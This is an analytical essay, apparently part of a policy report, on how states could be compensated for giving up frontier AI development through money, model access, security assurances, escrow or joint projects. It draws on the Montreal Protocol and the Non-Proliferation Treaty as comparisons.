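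In June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to phase out CFCs and set up a fund for developing countries. *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that the fund was to have up to $240 million in its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. During the talks, China announced that it intended to join, and a day later India's environment minister said she would urge her government to do the same. The hardest dispute had been over how developing countries would get the new technology. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) credits the protocol's success to these negotiations, which produced the fund and guidelines for transferring substitutes.

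*Article 10* of the protocol, published by the Ozone Secretariat, sets out the rules of the Multilateral Fund. The richer members must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, on top of any other aid. An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing something without the banned chemical. For example, if a factory's new equipment for making refrigerators would cost $2 million with CFCs and $3 million with a substitute, the fund pays the $1 million difference.

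Donors and recipients have equal weight in running the fund. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the donors voting and most of the recipients voting, so neither group can impose its view of what counts as an agreed cost.

The Multilateral Fund approved $4.49 billion from 1991 to 2025 and paid out $3.90 billion of it, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The sums have been modest, averaging about $128 million a year, or less than $1 million a year per country. Most of the money went to the larger users of the chemicals. An early American review, *International Environment*, found that China had received 26 percent of the money by May 1997, and that over 80 percent of all funding had gone to projects such as converting factories.

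After 35 years, members of the Montreal Protocol still bargain over how much to pay for compliance. The protocol's fund is meant to cover all agreed costs, but members can disagree about which costs to include. The fund's last three-year budget, just short of $1 billion, was its largest ever, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. For 2027 to 2029, the protocol's experts estimated that the fund would need at least $1.2 billion, according to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat. In November 2026, the members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years (Ozone Secretariat).

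The fund could be this small because substitutes for CFCs existed or were being developed. Suppose refrigeration is worth 100 to a country and costs 10 with CFCs or 12 with a substitute. Switching lowers the country's net benefit from 90 to 88, so a payment of 2 compensates it. If there were no substitute, the country would have to give up refrigeration along with CFCs, and the payment would have to be 90.

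Experts disagree about whether the treaty led to substitutes for CFCs or the substitutes made the treaty possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that American manufacturers had already begun switching to safe alternatives, so an agreement was convenient for them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these counts with those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone.

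The numbers of patents and articles mentioning the 14 molecules were low and flat before 1987, then rose steeply. Dugoua estimates that patents increased by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. Another method, which uses a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals to get a closer match, gives increases of about 135 and 180 percent. Patents climbed gradually, rather than jumping at once and then falling back, as would be expected if companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was signed.

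Other causes are possible, given the timing. In March 1988, scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, which might have led companies to expect strict laws even without a treaty. Dugoua rules out one such cause, consumer pressure, because patents rose by a similar amount for molecules that consumers never encountered. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because recycling and more careful use made the first cuts cheap, while refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals. In Dugoua's interpretation, a modest but binding first step led companies to invest in research, which lowered the expected cost of the next step and made a full ban negotiable.

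The treaty also pressured countries to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban imports of products made with them. A developing country that stayed outside would have lost both the fund's money and some of its export markets, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the payments. The rules also helped companies in the rich countries. A manufacturer that gave up CFCs alone would have had higher costs than its competitors, but under the treaty they all had to switch. This removed the small positional loss, so the fund had to deal only with the absolute one.

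The members have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Companies developed hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes. These do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases (IISD), so in 2016 the members agreed to reduce them too.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear technology gives a state electricity, medical isotopes and research reactors, which are absolute gains, and the means to build a bomb, which is mostly a positional gain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to separate the two. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information"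 for that purpose.

Civilian and military enrichment are harder to separate in a factory than in a treaty. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 4 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb needs around 90 percent. But about three quarters of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 4 percent, because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the unwanted isotope at the start. A state that enriches uranium for reactors has therefore done most of the work needed to produce bomb material without breaking any promise.

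The nuclear treaty also leaves its members in unequal positions. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members, such as Sweden and Japan, may not have any nuclear weapons, whereas the naval treaty had allowed Japan a fleet three-fifths the size of America's.

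Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Finke's count it has 190 members, so around 185 have given up a weapon that five others keep. They joined partly because most states worry more about their neighbours than about the five. If Argentina and Brazil both renounce the bomb, neither falls behind the other, and their positional losses cancel as they do between navies that keep their ratio. But the gap between the five and the rest remains. India objected to this division and never signed. Pakistan and Israel never signed either. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many other members do not recognise.

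Access to peaceful nuclear technology was supposed to make giving up nuclear weapons worthwhile, but it may instead have helped states to build them. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

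India is the best-known example. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium made in the reactor for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports projects in fields such as medicine, farming and power generation. They found that since 1972, states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and reprocessing of reactor fuel, had been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests a narrower danger than Fuhrmann's results do. Fuel-cycle assistance teaches skills that a weapons programme also needs, whereas help with radiotherapy may carry little risk.

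In both studies, it is hard to tell whether assistance leads states to want weapons or wanting weapons leads them to seek assistance. Suppose 10 of 100 states secretly want a bomb and all 10 obtain civilian help as cover, while 40 of the other 90 obtain it for ordinary reasons. If five of the 10 later start a weapons programme, 10 percent of the assisted states will have started one and none of the unassisted states will have, even though the help made no state want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for threats, wealth and alliances, but they cannot observe secret intentions.

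Nicholas Miller, however, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. He argues that these programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but also attract attention from foreign intelligence services and make sanctions more painful, because the state depends on imported fuel and equipment. His finding does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, since a state can sign a cooperation agreement without ever building a power station. Together, the two findings suggest that the risk depends on what a supplier transfers and on how much the recipient has to lose by breaking the rules.

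A state that wanted a bomb for protection from an enemy could get that protection from a powerful ally's security guarantee, but not from technology. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with such guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical studies had produced conflicting results.

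These comparisons can be biased in either direction. Allies tend to protect states in danger, which are also the most tempted to build a bomb, so the raw numbers may understate the effect of guarantees. But if an ally offers protection only to states that have already agreed to do without nuclear weapons, the numbers overstate it.

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. It gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under heavy American pressure, while continuing to rely on American forces for its defence. Scholars disagree about how such guarantees work. Gene Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the threat to withdraw protection restrained West Germany, which would make a guarantee partly a form of coercive leverage. Alexander Lanoszka disagrees in *Atomic Assurance*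 (2018), a study of several American allies. He thinks coercion mattered less than others assume, that troops on the ground make a guarantee believable, and that an ally is easier to stop before it starts a programme than after. He found that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States was the most useful means of ending a programme already under way.

The value of a guarantee depends on whether the state receiving it believes the guarantor will honour it. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. These assurances were weaker than a promise to defend Ukraine, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A government asked to give up a source of military power today would probably want more than such assurances.

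The statistical evidence on these questions is thin. Only ten states are known or widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, so a different judgement about when one or two programmes began can change a result. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many proposed causes and found that most did little to explain or predict which states sought weapons. The studies fit the view that security guarantees addressed a fear that technology transfer did not, but they do not establish how large either effect was.

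### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology more than it resembles battleships or CFCs, because it provides both absolute and positional gains. But its peaceful and hostile uses are even harder to separate. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, and inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, whereas the owner of an AI model can switch from a peaceful use to a hostile one by typing a new instruction.

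The naval treaty could rely on counting because ships took years to build and their tonnage was a fair guide to their strength. It is not obvious what AI negotiators should count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that computing power is a workable equivalent. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, and many of the steps in making the chips can each be done by only one to three companies. By comparison, between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control.

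Chips are easy to count, but like shipyards, they indicate what a state can build rather than what it has built. American companies have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, yet their models lead by only four to nine months. A treaty that froze computing power at 7 to 1 would look humiliating in Beijing, while one that froze capabilities near their present levels would have to rely on test scores, which depend on the choice of test. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing. A state with better researchers could then gain ground without adding chips, and competition might shift to algorithms, as it shifted to cruisers in the 1920s after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

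The Montreal Protocol was also easier to verify. Scientists can measure banned gases in the atmosphere, whatever governments report, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. Scientists recently found more of one industrial by-product, HFC-23, than countries' reports could account for, and the protocol's members discussed the gap in November 2026.

The size of the absolute loss also differs. The Multilateral Fund had to cover only the extra cost of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has approved $4.5 billion in 35 years. Some estimates of the gain from AI are several times 1 percent of world output, which is itself more than $1 trillion a year. Existing models and narrow AI systems could replace some of what later systems would do, but compensation for the rest would have to be closer to the payment of 90 in the refrigeration example than to the payment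 of 2.

Three cases are not enough to show how states would behave over AI, particularly as war, recession and domestic politics influenced each of them. All three also ended in signed agreements, so they provide little evidence of how often states fail to find acceptable terms. At the Geneva conference of 1927, for example, the same three naval powers tried to apply the method that had succeeded in Washington five years earlier to smaller ships, but left without a treaty.

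## Which part each form of benefit-sharing can replace

In the worked example, a rival that kept developing frontier AI passed on 80 percent of the absolute gain, which left the state that had stopped 52 short of what it could expect from racing. Real governments would have to share something more specific than a percentage. Dennis and colleagues sort the possibilities into money, access to finished AI systems, and the resources for developing them. A provider could also offer security assurances, or a say in how it builds and uses its own AI.

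### Money, access and resources

Money is the most flexible form of benefit-sharing. A recipient state can spend it on AI or anything else, so the state may value cash more than goods of the same price. If frontier AI would have raised a country's income by 5 percent, a yearly payment equal to that increase replaces the lost income. The payment replaces the health gains AI would have brought only if the treatments exist and someone will sell them.

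Governments have a poor record of making such payments. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Companies could pay instead. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise to donate part of any future profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns with a similar aim, but by early 2025 the press had reported that it planned to drop the cap.

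Access to finished systems directly replaces most of the productivity gain, because most of that gain comes from using AI. For poor countries, the obstacles are price and infrastructure. In January 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Subsidies or lower local prices would make subscriptions more affordable but would not improve infrastructure. Price and infrastructure matter little to a rich country that has stopped developing frontier AI, so access could make up for nearly all of its loss in ordinary business and research.

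Development resources are harder to use because computing power, skilled staff, data and training methods are each of limited value without the others. A poor country that receives only chips may therefore gain little. China already has the staff and data, but its developers are short of chips, so the same shipment would do far more there. It would also do more for China's position, since a data centre that serves hospitals can usually train models too. Sharing resources is thus most effective between rivals, where it is also most dangerous to the provider.

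### Security assurances and a say in decisions

A security assurance gives the recipient no AI. It may be a promise to defend the recipient or a promise not to use AI against it. In the worked example, a state loses 40 if it ends up behind. If most of that loss comes from fear of attack or coercion, a believable promise reduces it.

Suppose a state receives the promise only if it stops, and the promise halves its loss from 40 to 20. If the rival also shares 80 percent of the absolute gain, the state ends with 48 − 20 = 28 instead of 8. That is 32 less than it would get by racing, compared with 52 less without the promise. If the promise removed the whole loss, the state would end up only 12 short, which is the part of the absolute gain that the rival kept.

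The provider stays ahead throughout and gives up only what it would have gained by threatening the other state. A state probably loses more by falling under a rival's control than the rival gains by controlling it, so both can benefit from such a deal. They can't both benefit when the provider pays the other state 40 for its lost position.

Assurances do nothing for a state's prestige, and a state can't easily accept protection from the country it fears. South Korea could rely on American troops against North Korea, but China could hardly rely on them against the United States. A promise of American restraint would be more useful to China, but it is harder to make believable than a promise to help an ally.

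Decision rights range from a seat on an advisory committee to a veto. A provider might let other states add their own safety tests, send scientists to its research projects or block certain military uses. None of this makes the recipient's economy more productive, but a veto directly affects the recipient's position, because a lead gives the provider less advantage over a rival that can block its use. Taking part in decisions may also replace some lost prestige.

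| What the provider shares | Absolute gain it can replace | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Lost income, in full if the payment is large enough | Small, unless the recipient buys arms with it |
| Supervised access to a model | Most of the productivity gain and much of the gain in research | Small at first, but the recipient may come to depend on the provider |
| A copy of the model | The same, even after a quarrel | Large if the model is near the frontier |
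| Chips, staff, data and methods | Little if the recipient lacks the other inputs, much if it has them | Large, because the recipient can train its own models |
| Security assurances | None directly | Less harm from being behind, with no change in rank |
| Decision rights | None directly | Large if they include a veto |

### Where benefit-sharing becomes power-sharing

Supervised access to a model is normally benefit-sharing. An unrestricted copy of the model, offensive weapons or a veto over the provider's plans would be power-sharing, because they change what the two states can do to each other. Many transfers fall between the two. A grant that pays for a few clinics does not affect the balance of power, but a permanent share of the AI industry's profits could pay for an army. A model that would greatly shift the balance if China received it would barely shift it if Luxembourg did. Even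 a defensive system can shift the balance, since a state that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less reason to fear retaliation.

A provider can reduce the power it transfers by sharing an older model, a narrow one built for medicine, or one that runs slowly and under supervision. Sharing older models lets the provider pass on most of the absolute gain while keeping most of its positional gain. If AI adds a steady half point a year to growth, a country that always receives models a year late still has about 90 percent of the gain in output after ten years. In cyber operations, though, a year is longer than America's current lead over China. If AI progressed very fast, the delay would also substantially reduce the recipient's absolute gain.

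A state with a serious frontier AI programme may refuse to give it up in exchange for benefits alone. It would lose position relative to other states as well as income, and if the provider later broke the deal, it would have neither its own programme nor the promised help. A government that wants such a rival to stop its programme may therefore have to share power with it too.

### Why a shared lead is no lead

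Suppose the United States has an AI capability of 100, China has 70 and a third state has 50. If the United States gives China full use of its best model, China also has 100. Chinese firms can then be as productive as American ones, and China's lead over the third state grows from 20 to 50, but China has no lead over the United States. The United States loses its lead of 30 over China and keeps its lead of 50 over the third state.

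Access to a rival's model can therefore give a state a positional gain over other states, though not over that rival. This matters to governments that worry more about a neighbour than about the leading power. If the United States gave India a better model than Pakistan could get, India would gain an edge in South Asia without coming any closer to overtaking the United States. Selective sharing like this can compensate one state for its loss while creating a new loss for its neighbour. Pakistan would then want the same model, and India would lose its edge if Pakistan got it.

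Assuming full use is also generous, because a provider that runs the model on its own servers can slow it down, limit what it will do and keep better models to itself. The two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 while testing unreleased models, so a foreign government with the best access on sale would still have been behind.

If a provider shared everything, including its newest models, each state in the worked example would have the absolute gain of 60 and neither would be ahead. Each would therefore have as much as it could expect from racing. Power-sharing can replace the positional part, but the provider loses its lead. The provider would agree only if the arrangement spared it something else, such as the danger of the race.

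### Access that the provider can withdraw

A recipient state that depends on a provider's servers can lose its access overnight. If that access is worth 48 to the state and an open-weight model on its own machines would be worth 40, it loses 8 when it is cut off, so it should concede no more than 8 to keep its access. If it has no alternative, it might concede up to 48.

Dependence can raise this figure further. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that has planned around shared benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never received them. Suppose hospitals and tax offices have reorganised around the foreign model, and going back would cost 15. Sharing would have made up for the state's absolute loss but worsened its positional loss, because the state would now concede up to 63 to keep its access, which is more than the access was ever worth.

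A provider can also create the need that its benefit-sharing meets. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that preserves its lead. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object more generally that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and they expect the present approach to reinforce American and Chinese power. They suggest that poorer countries look for bargaining power of their own, and give the example of India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could therefore bargain with access to that market.

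If a recipient holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, on its own machines, the provider cannot recall them, although the recipient will still need chips and will fall behind without newer versions. But the provider also cannot withdraw the model in response to misuse. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, worries about a recipient that leaves an agreement and "walk[s] away" with the chips and weights it has received. He wants sharing to empower recipients and to hold up if they defect, but nobody has yet designed a way to do both fully.

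Joint control is a possible compromise whose effect depends on the rules. Finke mentions proposals in which the members of an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This protects a weaker state from a secret race, but applied to a shared model it would also let the provider cut off the hospitals' access. If either party could run the model without the other's key, the hospitals would keep their access, but neither party could stop the other from misusing the model. The parties might therefore require one key for medical and commercial uses and two for training a successor, but they would need hardware that can reliably tell these uses apart.

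### Promises from a state that has pulled far ahead

A provider's incentives may change once the other state has stopped competing. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its bargain only while the laggard could re-enter the race. A provider that gets far enough ahead also has little reason to fear punishment for breaking a promise.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study an extreme version of this problem. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but a rival that believed it was might go to war to prevent it.

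In the model, a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack at once, in which case each side loses *c*. If the rival holds back, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. If the leader uses it, the rival loses more than *c*, while the leader gains *V* if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

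Some costly gestures don't help the rival work out whether the leader is aggressive. Suppose the leader must pay 50 for a reassuring project whether or not it later attacks. By the time it has its advantage, the 50 is already spent, so an aggressive leader still gains *V* by attacking. An aggressive leader would also be willing to spend the 50, because doing so gives it time, so both kinds of leader would make the gesture.

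A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise can work if it is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 200, a penalty of 50 changes nothing, while one of 200 gives even an aggressive leader no reason to attack. Damage to a country's reputation probably won't be large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage might not care what others think of it. According to Finke, reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and nobody knows whether they will.

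The leader could instead place something valuable in escrow, which means giving it to a third party that returns it only if the leader keeps its word. But even a large deposit may become small relative to the leader's economy. If a country deposits 5 percent of its annual output and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth half a percent of output. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

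They find AI chips promising as a deposit of this kind. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The deposit would do little to deter an attack if most US chips stayed at home.

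The penalty could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions returned a set time after one participant complained, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar mechanism might shut down a leader's military data centres after a first strike. It would need sensors that neither side could fool, since a rival could otherwise disable the leader's defences by faking an attack.

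Even with a perfectly designed penalty, the rival has to judge the people who will be in office when the advantage arrives, not those who signed the agreement. The government may change at the next election, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once they have the means. Patell and Guest propose that Congress take more control over decisions to use force, which would make a sudden change of policy harder. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. But developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove many safeguards.

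These obstacles look smaller given the rival's own uncertainty. Suppose a war now would do the rival 30 units of harm and a later attack by the leader would do 100. The rival then has reason to go to war only if it thinks the chance of a later attack is above 30 percent. If it is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage and thinks the leader is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, that chance is 50 percent. If it also thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, the chance of attack falls to 25 percent, and the rival waits. A moderately convincing assurance might therefore be enough to prevent a war, and it might not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

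Avoiding war requires less than replacing the positional loss. Restraint in Patell and Guest's sense covers only threats to a country's survival. A leader could honour it completely and still use its models as leverage in a trade dispute, so a state considering renunciation would also need promises about access.

Gradual steps reduce what either side can lose from a broken promise. The renouncing state could halt its programme without dismantling it, receive a first transfer, and only then dismantle part of it. If the provider shared its 48 in eight instalments of 6, a recipient that took one and left would gain only 6. This works as long as the renouncing state can still return to the race. Each step makes its return slower, so the last steps need some other safeguard, such as escrow or joint control.

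### Sharing that strengthens a rival

The provider also has reasons to fear sharing. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, partial help can draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Even supervised access transfers some capability, because the recipient can train its own model on the answers it gets. A provider can restrict such use in its contracts and watch for suspicious patterns, but access would still give a determined government a better chance of gaining that capability than it had before.

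The safest things to share with a rival are those that help both sides. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States sharing data on satellite positions with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites. AI that detects new diseases or repairs widely used software might qualify too. These are absolute gains in the strict sense, and the provider loses little when its rival has them.

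Computing power is riskier to share, but the risk depends on how it is provided. A cloud provider can classify what its customers are running and withdraw the service if a customer begins training a large model. Chips delivered to the recipient's own territory need controls built into the hardware, and more research is needed to establish whether a well-funded state could defeat them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends offering partner countries useful applications to reduce their demand for frontier-scale computing of their own. This would replace an absolute gain but also protect the American lead, so a partner that fears dependence might decline.

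If states expect compensation for slowing or stopping their AI programmes, a state with a small programme has a reason to expand it before negotiating. Basing compensation on each state's capabilities at a date before negotiations began would weaken this incentive, though states would then argue over which date to use and how to test capabilities.

### When every developer has stopped

The cases so far assume that one state has stopped developing frontier AI while another keeps producing new benefits to share. Under mutual renunciation, nobody produces new benefits, so there are none to share. This supply problem affects the absolute gain, the part that benefit-sharing is otherwise best at replacing.

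Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, existing models would remain available. Only members could carry out internationally supervised AI activities, or own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state would have to join to keep these benefits. This is a strong incentive for a country that mostly uses other people's models. It is a weaker one for the United States and China, which already have good models and would be giving up the next ones.

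Sharing existing models between those two would mostly redistribute position. Suppose that after a halt, the leader's models are worth 30 to it in absolute terms and the laggard's are worth 27 to it. The leader's frozen lead is worth +10 to the leader and −10 to the laggard. If the leader shares its best model, the laggard gains 3 in absolute terms and 10 in position, while the leader loses 10 in position. The same transfer would have been mainly benefit-sharing during ordinary development, but after a halt it is mainly power-sharing.

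Because so many people in poor countries do not yet use AI, wider use of existing models there could bring large absolute gains long after development had stopped. But those gains would go to the countries that had lost least from the halt, and would not compensate the states whose consent the halt depended on.

Narrow systems are the main source of new technology under a halt. Developers could keep building models for medical imaging, fraud detection or protein design, and states could share the results. How much of the loss this would replace depends on how well narrow systems can substitute for general ones, which nobody has measured. Narrow systems would also need limits, because a sufficiently capable research system might help build the general system that the treaty forbids.

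Money creates no new benefit either. If two equal states each lose 60 by stopping and one pays the other 20, the payer loses 80 and the recipient 40, so the total is still 120. A payment can persuade a reluctant state to join if the payer values the reduction in danger highly enough, but it cannot fully compensate both. Funds tied to the AI industry would be especially unreliable. If development stopped, company profits might never reach the threshold in a Windfall Clause. A fund that held shares in AI companies, another option Dennis and colleagues describe, would probably lose value on the day governments announced the halt, just when it had to start paying.

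### One joint project

Another answer is to stop national programmes but continue the work in a single international project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making one institution the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Members would prohibit all other training runs above a set amount of computing (they suggest 10^24 FLOP) but would not restrict narrow systems. The consortium would distribute its benefits equitably among members. Hausenloy et al. expect the first benefits to be scientific results, partly because sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing.

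In principle, a joint project deals with both parts of the loss, because new benefits keep arriving and no member has a national lead. In the worked example's unequal pair, racing is worth 76 to the leader and 44 to the laggard before subtracting the shared danger. If a joint project produced the full absolute gain, each would have 60. The leader would give up 16, so it would join if the project reduced the danger by more than 16. For the leader to accept a complete halt, the reduction would have to exceed 76.

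Assuming the full gain is optimistic, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to begin with models no more capable than those of 2023, make them provably safe, and expand their abilities slowly. The consortium would pause whenever it could not prove that a design was safe. Suppose this caution halves the absolute gain to 30. The leader then gives up 46 and the laggard 14. If the project never gets past its first stage, the members face the supply problem again.

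The consortium would not eliminate positional advantage, because its staff would know how to build the most advanced systems and its host country might be able to seize them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, strict secrecy and careful vetting of staff. They also accept that security may require many states to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most sensitive research. The other states would receive benefits without the knowledge that brings power, an inequality similar to that in the nuclear treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

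Researchers disagree about whether to give a joint project special permission. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several proposals for an international laboratory but recommend no exemption for one. Under their proposed treaty, developers above a computing threshold could continue until public safety institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, and governments would then pause its development. This would keep new benefits coming for longer, but national competition would also continue. A joint laboratory reduces the haste that competition causes, but it could still lose control of what it builds.

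### Sharing while development continues

O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, avoids the supply problem by letting frontier development continue. The United States, its democratic allies and other members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement. Recipients could choose among subsidised access, help in adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, training for local staff, and cash. The agreement relies on the threat of exclusion, since the United States and its allies supply more than 90 percent of the value in the chip supply chain, and members that broke the rules could lose both chips and models.

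Sharing the absolute gain from frontier AI suits states that never had much chance of leading. In the worked example, an equal rival that renounces frontier AI and receives no share of the benefits loses 100. A state with a 5 percent chance of ending ahead loses 64, because it would almost certainly have ended behind anyway. If the provider shares 80 percent of the absolute gain, the smaller state's loss falls to 16 and the equal rival's to 52.

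Chips for Peace offers a rival much less. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member, and the chip controls that enforce the agreement also give the United States leverage. He suggests that future recipients help write the terms from the beginning, which might produce better guarantees of access. Helping to write the terms would not give them a lead, and the agreement does not require the leading states to give up theirs.

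In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies build frontier models together instead of relying on shared access. They argue that a country without its own frontier models will be dependent if it adopts American or Chinese systems and weak if it does not. They accept that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial purposes, but they expect security agencies to prevent the release of more dangerous models, which would leave countries that rely on open ones further behind.

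The case for pooling rests on fixed costs. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not, so ten countries can share one model for little more than the price of training it once. The hardware for a leading computing cluster is projected to cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, or roughly $2 billion for each of ten equal partners. Guaranteed access and a share in decisions would replace much of the absolute gain for members and reduce foreign suppliers' leverage over them.

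The partners would start with far less computing power than the United States. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had AI computing equivalent to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up for this with better methods and by attracting researchers home. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left years ago and have good jobs in California, whom the partnership would still have to recruit. The project would also run on American-designed chips for the foreseeable future, so the partners would still depend on the United States for hardware even if they no longer depended on it for models.

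The partnership can be useful to its members without reaching first place. A model somewhat behind the frontier would still give them a fallback if a supplier cut them off, and that alone reduces what the supplier can demand. If the United States and China agreed to halt, however, the partnership would be another developer that had to stop. If the middle powers carried on alone, they could sell new benefits to the two states that had given up frontier AI, which would then depend on them and fall behind.
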